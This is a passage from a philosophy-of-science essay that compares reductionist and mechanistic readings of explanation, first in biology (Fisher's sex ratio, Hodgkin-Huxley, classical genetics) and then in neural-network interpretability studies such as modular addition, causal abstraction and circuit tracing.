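This grows with m when x is below 1/2 and shrinks with m when x is above 1/2. At x = 1/2 it equals 2 whatever m is, and selection no longer favours either sex. Fisher also accounted for the effort of raising each sex. If a son takes twice as much effort to raise as a daughter, the ratio settles at one son for every two daughters, where parents put equal total effort into each sex.

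Sober argued in 1983 that Fisher's argument explains the sex ratio without tracing any actual sequence of causes, because the population would have reached the same ratio from almost any starting point. A mechanist could instead point to meiosis, which in humans and fruit flies gives half the sperm an X chromosome and half a Y, so about half the offspring are male. This explains one couple's chances of having a son, but not why the arrangement lasts. In some species of fruit fly, certain males carry an X chromosome that disables sperm with a Y, so nearly all their offspring are daughters. Fisher's argument explains why genes that restore sons do well once such an X has spread. It also applies to birds, in which the mother's chromosomes determine the sex of the young.

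The argument assumes that males compete for mates across the whole population, so it is not pure mathematics either. W. D. Hamilton showed in 1967 that when the offspring of n mothers mate only among themselves before the daughters leave, the stable fraction of sons is (n − 1)/2n. With two mothers this is a quarter, and many small parasitic wasps do produce far more daughters than sons.

Fisher's argument depends on causal facts about who mates with whom, but it leaves out the stages by which any population arrived at its sex ratio. Natural selection is a mechanism under a loose enough definition, and philosophers have debated since 2005 whether it fits the stricter ones. That debate is partly about words. The more substantial point is that adding the stages, or the molecules, would not improve Fisher's answer to his question. His case counts against the claim that smaller parts always give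 better explanations, and against any mechanist who thinks that every good biological explanation describes a mechanism.

A similar question arises about nerve impulses. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the currents that produce an impulse, before anyone had identified the ion channels that carry them. Craver judged the model deficient as an explanation because it gives too little detail about the underlying molecules. Levy replied in 2013 that the model explains partly by leaving the molecules out, because the cell's behaviour is the combined result of a very large number of molecular events. Suppose a membrane has 10,000 channels and each is open with a probability of 0.3, independently of the rest. About 3,000 will be open, with a standard deviation of 46, or 1.5% of that number. The voltage hardly depends on which ones are open. Levy's reply works for the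 impulse as a whole, but explaining why the probability changes with voltage still requires the channel's structure.

### Nagel with looser conditions

Philosophers have also defended the model of reduction that the mechanists set out to replace. In *Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?*, Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann (2010) argue that the usual objections to it either disappear on closer inspection or turn out to be open philosophical questions. Like Schaffner, they require only that the reducing theory, with suitable assumptions, yield something close to the older law. *Nagel on reduction* uses classical genetics and the physics of heat as its two test cases.

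Hull's objection was that no neat molecular formula matches a term such as "dominant". But a deduction does not need one. Suppose that organisms separate their chromosomes by several different molecular processes, M₁, M₂ and M₃:

1. Every organism with ordinary meiosis uses M₁, M₂ or M₃.
2. Each of these processes puts one allele of a pair in half the gametes and the other allele in the rest.
3. Therefore alleles segregate in every organism with ordinary meiosis.

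The conclusion follows even if the three processes have no molecular feature in common. Critics who demanded a one-to-one match were objecting to Schaffner's stricter version of the model, so this part of the case against Nagel was weaker than it seemed. The first premise could be hard to establish, because biologists would have to know that the list of processes is complete. Kitcher's objection still applies, because the deduction establishes that alleles segregate without showing what the three processes share.

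The model is hard to satisfy even in physics. Dizadji-Bahmani (2012) examined two recent attempts to derive the second law of thermodynamics from statistical mechanics and judged them only partially successful.

The remaining dispute between Nagel's defenders and the mechanists is partly verbal. Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann analyse how two theories about much the same subject matter relate, while mechanists analyse how biologists explain particular phenomena, and one can accept both analyses. The two sides still disagree about whether deduction gives biology anything that a description of the mechanism does not. In a 2011 paper, Dizadji-Bahmani and his colleagues identified a possible benefit of reduction, that evidence for either theory then also supports the other. Genetics and cytology already had much of this benefit in 1916, when Bridges predicted an extra chromosome from the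 colour of a fly's eyes. He needed the bridge statement that genes are parts of chromosomes, but he did not need to derive the laws of genetics from cytology.

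## How neural-network interpretability took up the idea of mechanism

Researchers can read and change every number in an artificial neural network, whereas biologists have to infer most of what happens inside a nerve cell. Yet researchers often cannot explain why a network gives a particular output. Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a trained network's behaviour by its internal causal structure. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, trace it to studies of image-recognition networks and note that much of the early work appeared on blogs and forums. Chris Olah, a leading figure in the field, compared the task to working out what a compiled program does. Few interpretability researchers draw on philosophy, but several philosophers now argue that these researchers are looking for mechanisms in the philosophers' sense.

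### Weights, activations and interventions

A neural network is a calculation made of many simple steps. Its units, called neurons, are arranged in layers. A typical neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are mostly right, after which they stay fixed. The numbers that neurons pass on are called activations, and they change with the input.

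A simple network might have only two neurons, which receive the numbers a and b. The first neuron, with weights 1 and −1, computes a − b. The second, with weights −1 and 1, computes b − a. The output is the sum of their activations. Researchers can intervene on such a network by ablation, which removes a component's contribution, or by patching, which replaces an activation with the one from a run on a different input.

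| Run | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a = 5, b = 2** | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| **a = 9, b = 2** | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| **a = 5, b = 2, first neuron ablated** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **a = 5, b = 2, first neuron patched from the run with a = 9** | 7 | 0 | 7 |

Ablation resembles deleting the gene for a receptor in a mouse. Ablating the second neuron would make no difference in these runs, but it would if b were larger than a. The result of an ablation therefore depends on the inputs researchers choose.

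A feature is a property of the input or task that a network represents in its activations. The first neuron here represents how far a exceeds b. In larger networks, one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers also look for features in directions, which are weighted combinations of many neurons' activations. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that people use "feature" both for the property and for the neuron or direction that represents it. A circuit is a set of connected components that researchers propose as the mechanism of a particular behaviour.

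### Reduction or mechanism

A behavioural theory consists of generalizations about what a network outputs for given inputs, without reference to its internals. For the two-neuron network, the theory is that it outputs the distance between a and b. One can read an explanation of this behaviour in two ways.

On the reduction reading, the researcher deduces the behavioural theory from the weights and bridge statements:

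1. *Weights.* The output is max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a).
2. *Bridge statement.* The distance between two numbers is the larger minus the smaller.
3. *Deduction.* If a is at least b, the first term is a − b and the second is zero. If b is larger, the first is zero and the second is b − a. The output is therefore always the distance.

To explain a behaviour as a mechanism, the researcher describes the parts, activities and organization that produce it. For example, two neurons subtract the same pair of inputs in opposite orders, each replaces a negative result with zero, and the output adds the two results.

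Both readings fit this network, but they set different standards. Anyone can deduce what a network does when given 5 and 2 by running it, which meets the reductionist's demand for that case without identifying any meaningful parts. A description of a mechanism can succeed when it is only approximately accurate, but it fails if it gets the intermediate steps wrong, even if it predicts every output.

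### The philosophers' case for mechanisms

In 2024 Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook argued that researchers should study complex AI systems much as biologists study organisms, by working out how a system's parts are organized to produce its behaviour. They wanted a coordinated programme of experiments instead of separate techniques. They thought researchers should look for parts that are robust patterns and help explain behaviour, which need not be neurons.

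Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) connects this programme to Bechtel and Richardson's decomposition and localization, and adds recomposition, which means building a model from the parts. His best example is a 2021 study by Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI of how an image-recognition network detects curves. They sorted the neurons in its first five layers into families and traced the connections between them. Early neurons respond to simple striped patterns, later ones to lines, and later ones still to curves. Cammarata and colleagues then set the weights of a blank network by hand to follow this account, and its curve detectors responded much like the trained ones. This shows that the proposed circuit can detect curves, but showing that the original network depends on it requires interventions on that network.

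Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further and build mechanisms into the definition of the field. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), they require an explanation to have four properties:

- *Model-level.* It explains the network itself and not the larger system around it, such as a chatbot that can search the web.
- *Ontic.* It refers to things that are really there, and not to convenient fictions.
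- *Causal-mechanistic.* It follows the process from input to output without gaps, instead of citing correlations, purposes or general laws.
- *Falsifiable.* Experiments could show it to be wrong.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the first requirement reflects how the field happened to develop. The third favors mechanisms, but a definition cannot show that derivations from weights would explain less. To support that claim, they point out that researchers know every part of a network exactly and still do not understand it, which they take to illustrate the pitfalls of reductionism. A follower of Nagel could answer that these researchers have the premises about weights and lack only the bridge statements.

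Their concept of explanatory faithfulness is more useful for distinguishing the readings. An explanation is faithful in this sense if its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer, whereas behavioural faithfulness requires only that its outputs match the network's.

Williams and colleagues defend the mechanism reading against critics who call the field reductionist. They argue that mechanisms exist at many levels and that researchers who study them need not treat the lowest level as the most important. They also doubt that a network has one true decomposition, since the best way to divide it may depend on the researcher's goal, such as controlling its outputs or understanding how it generalizes. These points answer critics who think interpretability must always favour the smallest parts, but they do not address the reduction reading as defined above, because a derivation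 can start from descriptions at any level.

### Whether a network is a mechanism

A strict mechanist may object that neural networks are not mechanisms. Rabiza derives this objection from Craver's requirement that a complete explanation describe all the relevant parts and activities. A network is usually a mathematical description, and the computer that runs it multiplies tables of numbers and has no separate physical part for each neuron. The same network could also run on very different hardware.

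Rabiza gives two replies. First, following Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver, he says that an account of what a network's components do is a mechanism sketch that leaves out the hardware on purpose. Second, he says that a computing system can be a "functional mechanism", whose components have the function of manipulating symbols or numbers according to rules. Piccinini's example is the Turing machine, an imaginary device that reads and writes letters on a tape. What the tape and the reading device do can explain the machine's computations, even if nobody builds the machine.

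An account of a network that leaves out the hardware is closer to a mechanism schema than to a sketch. For Machamer, Darden and Craver, a sketch has gaps that nobody can yet fill, but engineers know how chips multiply numbers. Rabiza's better argument is that hardware details seldom matter to the questions researchers ask, except where speed is important, as in a self-driving car. Interpretability can bottom out at multiplication and addition, as molecular biology does at molecules and ions. A running network is still a physical process in which an ablation changes what the computer does next.

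This reply also helps Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who say that ontic explanations consist of real, physical entities but who also describe networks as inherently abstract. Rabiza himself concludes only that decomposition and localization help researchers understand networks, whatever networks ultimately are.

### How a network adds numbers on a circle

In modular addition, numbers start again from zero after reaching a limit, like hours on a clock. Modulo 7, for example, 3 + 6 = 2, because 9 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add modulo 113. It has one layer of 512 neurons, preceded by a step called attention, which combines information from different positions in the input. The network receives the two numbers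 to add, a and b, followed by an equals sign. It then scores each of the 113 possible answers and picks the one with the highest score.

Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network does this with angles:

1. It represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle, and b by another point on the same circle. Here w = 2πk/113, and k is a whole number called the frequency.
2. It combines these to get the angle of the sum:
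   - cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   - sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).
4. It does this for several frequencies and adds up the results.

A cosine has its highest value, 1, when the angle is a whole number of turns. This happens at every frequency when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, which is true when c is the correct answer.

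The same calculation works by hand for 3 + 6 modulo 7. With k = 1, 3 has the coordinates (−0.90, 0.43) and 6 has (0.62, −0.78). Step 2 gives (−0.22, 0.97), which is the point for 2. The scores for all seven answers are:

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **3.00** |
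| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

Each frequency alone ranks 2 first, but only by 0.38. The runners-up differ between frequencies (1 and 3 for k = 1, 5 and 6 for k = 2), so adding the columns widens the lead to 3.5.

With 113 possible answers, a single frequency barely separates the correct answer, which scores 1, from the best wrong answer, which scores 0.998. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that higher frequencies have sharper peaks but also more of them, so the network needs several circles at once. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied mainly used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

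### What the interventions showed

Nanda and colleagues found these frequencies by looking for repeating patterns in the weights and activations. A sum of five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. They also identified ten directions in the neurons' activations, two for each frequency, with one tracking cos(w(a + b)) and the other sin(w(a + b)). They then changed parts of the network and measured its loss, which is close to zero when the network gives the right answer a probability close to 1. Guessing at random among 113 answers gives a loss of about 4.7.

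| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas, each using one frequency | 0.00000025 |
| Remove all but the five frequencies from the scores | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activations | 0.00000012 |
| Remove only the ten directions | 5.27 |

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did not. The last two rows are the most convincing, because the network performs slightly better than the original when only the ten directions are kept and worse than chance when they are removed. Changing the inputs also makes the activations vary as predicted, so the case includes both kinds of experiment in Craver's test for components.

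The small improvements in loss suggest that the rest of the network's activity adds a little noise. They also show that the five-frequency account simplifies what the network does. The experiments provide more evidence about what the neurons pass on than about what attention and the neurons each contribute to producing it.

The account also helped to explain a delayed improvement in training that researchers call "grokking". Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right, but it got most of the remaining pairs wrong until about 10,000 passes through the data, when it quickly became almost perfect. By removing the five frequencies at different points in training, Nanda and colleagues found that the mechanism had formed before the answers alone could have revealed it. The network had begun to depend on the frequencies after about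 1,400 passes, but its answers to new pairs improved suddenly only after about 9,400, as a penalty on large weights removed what it had memorized.

A reductionist can still turn the account into a deduction. The bridge statements would be that the ten directions represent the sines and cosines of w(a + b). Together with the output weights, these imply that the scores are roughly a sum of cosines, with the highest score at the correct answer. Because the match is only approximate, this deduction is closer to Schaffner's model than to Nagel's. The reductionist and mechanistic readings share almost all their content in this case.

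### The clock and the pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) called the method above the "clock" and reported another method for the same task. It compared two transformers that added modulo 59, an ordinary one and one whose attention was constant. The clock's second step requires multiplying the information about a and b, but constant attention can only add it.

In the alternative method, the network takes the midpoint between the points for a and b. The midpoint lies inside the circle, like a topping on a pizza, and its direction from the centre identifies the answer. Averaging the cosines gives

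(cos(wa) + cos(wb))/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b)/2)

and the sines work the same way. The midpoint therefore lies at the angle w(a + b)/2, or directly opposite it if the first factor is negative. Doubling the angle removes this ambiguity, and the network can do so with operations like taking an absolute value, which two neurons that block negative numbers can perform, as in the network that computes distances. The score for an answer c is

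|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the clock's score. The first makes the signal weak when a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour dial, the pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 all have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are 8, 10 and 12. Modulo 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but at k = 1 the signal for two numbers that differ by 29 is only 3% as strong as for two equal numbers.

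Zhong and colleagues tested this by removing all but one circle from each network. The constant-attention network's accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between a and b, while the other network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. With one circle left, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the constant-attention network's scores, and the clock formula for about 75%. This network's overall accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

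Both methods give the sum modulo 59 and therefore fit the same behavioural theory. They differ only in their intermediate steps, so an explanation could be behaviourally faithful to both networks but explanatorily faithful to just one. But Zhong and colleagues' evidence included the pattern of errors, which supports Williams and colleagues' view that careful studies of behaviour can help to identify a mechanism.

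### What later work has concluded

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of one method, which resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem. According to the theorem, one can identify a number from its remainders if the divisors have no common factor. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. A prime modulus such as 113 has no smaller factors to use as divisors. In their account, neurons at each frequency instead pick out a group of answers that are close together on that frequency's circle, and only the correct answer belongs to a group at every frequency. They also found that the number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of the modulus, so multiplying the modulus by ten adds only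 a fixed number of circles.

Later that year, in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) made the stronger claim that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". They examined what the neurons receive from attention in hundreds of networks that add modulo 59. If a network used the clock, this input should already depend on a and b only through their sum. They found that the input mostly takes the form of the pizza's disc, whether attention is constant or not. This was true even of a trained "clock" network that Zhong and colleagues had published, where a flat disc captured more than 99% of the variation in one group of neurons.

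Most of the evidence from 2023 is consistent with this result. Nanda and colleagues found cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) in the neurons' outputs, whereas Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined their inputs. The two findings can both be right if the neurons do most of the computation that the clock account attributed partly to attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also used a different modulus and trained on much more of the data, so someone would have to examine the original network to confirm that the same is true of it. They acknowledge that their results concern only modular addition.

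Whether there are one or two mechanisms here depends partly on how much detail the description includes. The networks share a schema if they are described only in terms of McCracken and colleagues' abstract method. But Zhong and colleagues' two networks differed in how strongly their scores depended on a − b, and a more detailed account has to explain that difference.

Researchers in 2026 still rely on the circles. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes modular addition as fully reverse-engineered, which seems too confident given the dispute over the middle step. It extends the account to multiplication modulo 113, which had seemed to involve a less orderly method with many more frequencies because earlier researchers had arranged the numbers in their usual order. Modulo 7, every number except 0 is a power of 3: 6 is 3³, 4 is 3⁴ and 3 is 3¹. Multiplying 6 by 4 therefore amounts to adding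 the exponents modulo 6. The sum is 3 + 4 = 7, which is 1 modulo 6, so the answer is 3¹, or 3. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, the multiplication network also uses only a few frequencies and adds on a circle. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports repeating features that combine in a similar way in an image-generating network. The representation of numbers on circles has therefore held up better than the original account of how the network combines them.

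## Evidence for and against reading interpretability as mechanism discovery

The reduction and mechanism readings describe almost the same calculation for modular addition, so that case gives no basis for choosing between them. They differ more clearly when researchers try to prove facts about a network from its weights, and when they study language models far too large for such proofs.

### Proving accuracy from the weights

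Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right 99.92% of the time. Running a network on all 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs would prove its accuracy.

Each network has one attention head, which takes a weighted mixture of the four inputs. The mechanism has two steps:

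1. The head gives more weight to larger numbers. Each increase of 1 multiplies the weight by about 3.4.
2. The head copies the numbers it attends to into the scores for the 64 possible answers.

If the inputs are 3, 17, 41 and 40, the head gives 41 about 77% of the weight and 40 about 23%, so 41 gets the highest score.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that use different amounts of this knowledge. The table gives averages over the 151 networks:

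| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | about 141 trillion |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | about 34 million |
| Also treat all much smaller numbers as a group | 70.2% | about 2 million |

The second proof works because attention mixes its inputs. Gross and colleagues show that the network must be right about an input if it is right about every simple sequence that contains the input's largest number, its last number and copies of one other number from it. For the input 3, 17, 41, 40, the simple sequences include 3, 3, 41, 40 and 17, 17, 41, 40.

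The shortest proofs replace some of the weights with a simpler pattern and must assume that whatever it leaves out combines in the worst possible way. In the part of the network that sets the attention, the main pattern was about 620 times as strong as the next. Yet when Gross and colleagues separately simplified each of the matrices that make up this part, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They suspect that why such small errors don't add up often has no short explanation.

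The reduction reading has more support here than in genetics, where nobody completed a derivation like these. But only running the network on every input proves its true accuracy, which takes no understanding of the network, and the shorter proofs require someone to find the mechanism first. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was also tighter for networks whose weights fitted the description of the mechanism more closely. The leftover errors are a bigger problem for the reduction reading, because a proof has to allow for the worst possible effect of small errors that a description of a mechanism can leave out.

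*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs as a test of mechanistic explanations in general, since a good explanation should make the proof shorter and tighter. In 2024 Wilson Wu and colleagues applied this test to networks that combine rearrangements of five objects. Using their explanation, they proved at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, in about a third of the time it takes to check every input. They could get no useful guarantee from earlier explanations of the same kind of network, which showed that those explanations were incomplete.

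### Causal abstraction as a source of bridge statements

In a second method, researchers intervene on both a network and a simple algorithm and compare the results. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes x + y, stores the result at some location L, and then adds z. To test this, a researcher runs the network on 1, 2 and 3 but replaces the activations at L with those from a run on 4, 5 and 6. Geiger and colleagues call this form of patching an interchange intervention.

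| What L represents | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| x + y | (4 + 5) + 3 = 12 |
| Only x | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |

An algorithm is a constructive abstraction of a network if:

1. one can divide the network's variables into groups, leaving some unused, and assign one group to each variable of the algorithm,
2. there is a function that translates the activations of each group into a value of its variable, and
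3. an intervention on any of the groups has the same result, after translation, as the corresponding intervention on the algorithm.

Few networks match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines as the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

"The activations at L represent x + y" works much like a bridge statement, since it connects a term of the algorithm to the vocabulary of activations. But it has to hold during interventions that never occur when the network runs normally, which Nagel did not require. The third condition therefore also tests a claim about parts and what they do, and a mechanist can accept the whole method as a stricter version of Craver's experiments.

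Geiger and colleagues used it to compare two networks that classify how the meanings of two sentences are related. One, based on the language model BERT, was right 88% of the time on a difficult test, and the other was right 46% of the time. Swaps showed that the first network partly followed the structure of a logical algorithm for the task, while the second did not. This helps explain why one succeeded and the other failed, which the scores alone could not.

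### Maps that do the work themselves

Networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) allows the map to use directions instead of individual neurons. Its method searches for the rotation of the activations that makes the swaps match the algorithm best. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be a rotation, or even linear.

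Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it. The theorem assumes that:

- one could list the possible inputs, as one can list all texts,
- every layer keeps enough information to identify the input,
- every output is reachable from some state of every layer,
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables, and
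- the network solves the task.

If the activations identify the input, a complicated enough map can compute any intermediate value the algorithm would have. If every output is reachable, the map can also turn a swapped value into activations that produce the answer the algorithm requires. The map then performs most of the algorithm's computation instead of the network.

Sutter and colleagues got similar results in practice, even without the last assumption. They used sentences such as "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave a ring to", which a language model should continue with "Anna". Models with random weights cannot do this, but flexible maps still matched them perfectly to an algorithm for the task. Rotations came close to a perfect match only once a model had finished training. The flexible maps also failed on sentences with names absent from their own training data, which suggests they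 had partly memorized the answers.

This result counts most against the reduction reading. Nagel's two formal conditions don't limit how complicated a bridge statement can be, so with a flexible enough map one could "reduce" an algorithm to a network that cannot perform the task. A mechanist can object that the map is not part of the network, but that objection requires a rule about what counts as a part, and Franklin-Hall doubts that mechanists have one.

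The theorem doesn't apply if researchers may use only linear maps, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues found in *Parasite Features* (2026) that linear maps can mislead too. They imagine a language model that correctly chooses "is" or "are" by whether the subject is singular or plural. Someone adds a neuron with the value −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", but doesn't connect it to any later part of the model, so the model behaves as before.

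Suppose the model also has a direction that controls the verb, that its value is −0.5 for singular subjects, and that the model writes "are" when this value is positive. The sentence about a man has the coordinates (−1, −0.5), and the one about a woman (1, −0.5). A linear map can treat the diagonal between the two directions as a single feature. Swapping the woman's value of this feature into the man's sentence adds 1 to both coordinates and gives (0, 0.5), so the model writes "are". The subject's gender seems to control the verb, although the added neuron affects nothing.

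The 2026 paper calls such a combination a parasite feature. It reports finding them in trained language models, for grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using maps slightly more flexible than rotations.

Parasite features are also a problem for the mechanism reading because they can pass both halves of Craver's test. Changing the input changes the feature, and changing the feature changes the output, but a different direction is responsible for each effect. Similarly, if a biologist counted a patch of skin and a leg muscle as one part, sunlight would alter that part and stimulating it would move the leg. Biologists don't make this error because skin and muscle are visibly separate, whereas any two directions in a network combine into a third. Researchers can guard against this error by testing each direction separately.

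### Several explanations of one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the field's own tests single out one explanation. They used networks so small that they could list the candidates. One network computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to do this:

| a | b | a OR b | NOT (a AND b) | a AND NOT b | b AND NOT a | a XOR b |
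|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One algorithm computes the third and fourth columns and joins them with AND. Another computes the fifth and sixth and joins them with OR.

Méloux and colleagues studied a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each and found 85 circuits in it that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. They could interpret the neurons of each circuit as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations. When they started from algorithms instead, they tested only two and found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each algorithm.

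The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. The median network had 38 explanations of the first kind when its layers had two neurons, and about 910,000 when they had five. No network had exactly one. Networks that had to compute several functions at once had fewer, probably because less of the network was idle. A larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s still had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers.

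Some of this variety arises because Méloux and colleagues allowed only logic gates as descriptions of what a neuron computes. A neuron that adds a and b has an activation of 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if activations above 0.5 count as true, and AND if only those above 1.5 do, and they counted these as separate interpretations. Describing the neuron as adding its inputs avoids the choice. The restriction to logic gates doesn't explain the 85 circuits, though, since those differ in which neurons and connections they include.

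Having many explanations is a bigger problem for the mechanism reading than for the reduction reading. A law can follow from several sets of premises, and a reductionist may be content with any true set. Mechanists want to know which possible mechanism is the actual one, and here the usual tests leave thousands of candidates. Méloux and colleagues mention that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation lets people predict and control the network. Prediction and control are reasonable aims for an engineer, but settling for them gives up the distinction between how a network might work and how it actually works.

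Studies from 2026 suggest that the problem also occurs in larger models, though perhaps less severely. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative circuits are common when a language model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that swapping in other examples with the same meaning can be enough to produce a substantially different circuit.

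The choice of intervention matters too, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) explains:

| Arrangement of two parts | Disrupt one part in a working run | Restore one part in a disrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| Both are necessary | The behaviour fails | No improvement |
| Either is sufficient | No effect | The behaviour returns |

A researcher who uses only one of these interventions will therefore miss some parts. Geneticists have the same difficulty when deleting a gene has no effect because another gene compensates.

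Researchers disagree about whether the different circuits amount to different mechanisms. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites Bayat Makou and colleagues, who varied the inputs for a single task and found differently built circuits that performed the same computation. But when *Explanation Multiplicity* varied seven choices in the analysis, the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

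Separately trained networks can also differ from one another. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 networks that read a string of 0s and 1s and track, with 100% accuracy, whether the number of 1s so far is odd. The smallest group of units that carried this information in more than 90% of swaps had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Mechanists can easily accept this variation because each network may have its own mechanism. It is a bigger problem for reductionists who want one bridge statement for all networks with the same behaviour, much as Hull's cases of dominance were for Schaffner.

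### How much circuit tracing explains

Researchers cannot list every possible circuit in a large language model. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed another approach at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models:

1. They train a substitute for the model's layers of neurons, called a cross-layer transcoder. Few of its features are active at once, so each is easier to interpret than a neuron.
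2. They run a prompt through the model with this substitute in place, keeping the original attention patterns.
3. They draw a graph of how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer.
4. They test the graph by changing features in the original model.

In one well-known case, Claude had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph had features for Texas between those for Dallas and Austin, and when the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed to Sacramento. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* describes a later study that found small groups of ordinary neurons for the intermediate steps in this kind of question. Two different tools have detected the step, and detection by more than one tool is one of Craver's requirements for a real component.

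The method fails more often than it works. According to Knowledge Atlas' summary of the 2025 paper, the largest replacement model picked the same next word as the original model on only 50% of prompts. Researchers can correct this for a particular prompt by adding back the difference between the two models. Goodfire, an interpretability company, calls the result a local replacement model. Its output matches the original model's, but the correction itself remains unexplained.

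Anthropic's researchers found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they took their published examples from these successes. The figure is their own judgement of how often they gained some insight, not a measure of how much of the model's behaviour they explained. Anthropic says that even on short, simple prompts the method captures only a fraction of the computation, and that some of the mechanisms may be artefacts of the tools.

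One such artefact is a false shortcut. Suppose a model first computes whether a and b are both true, and then whether that result and c are both true. A transcoder can replace this with a single feature that responds when a, b and c are all true and writes directly to the later layer. This gives the same answer but omits the intermediate step. The penalty that keeps most features inactive can encourage such shortcuts because it is lower for one active feature than for two. The omission is an error if the goal is to describe the model's mechanism, but not if the goal is only to derive its answer.

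Most circuit-tracing results are mechanism sketches with large, acknowledged gaps. They are still better evidence for the mechanism reading than for the reduction reading, because where circuit tracing succeeds, researchers identify parts and activities and test intermediate steps. Several laboratories have since replicated and extended the work, according to Neuronpedia, a site that hosts interpretability tools.

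### Induction heads

Two findings about language models look like candidates for interfield theories in Darden and Maull's sense. The older one concerns in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic measured it by how much better a model predicts the 500th piece of a text than the 50th. They connected three kinds of observation:

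- *Training curves.* Early in training, in-context learning improves suddenly, and the curve of the model's overall loss has a small bump at that point.
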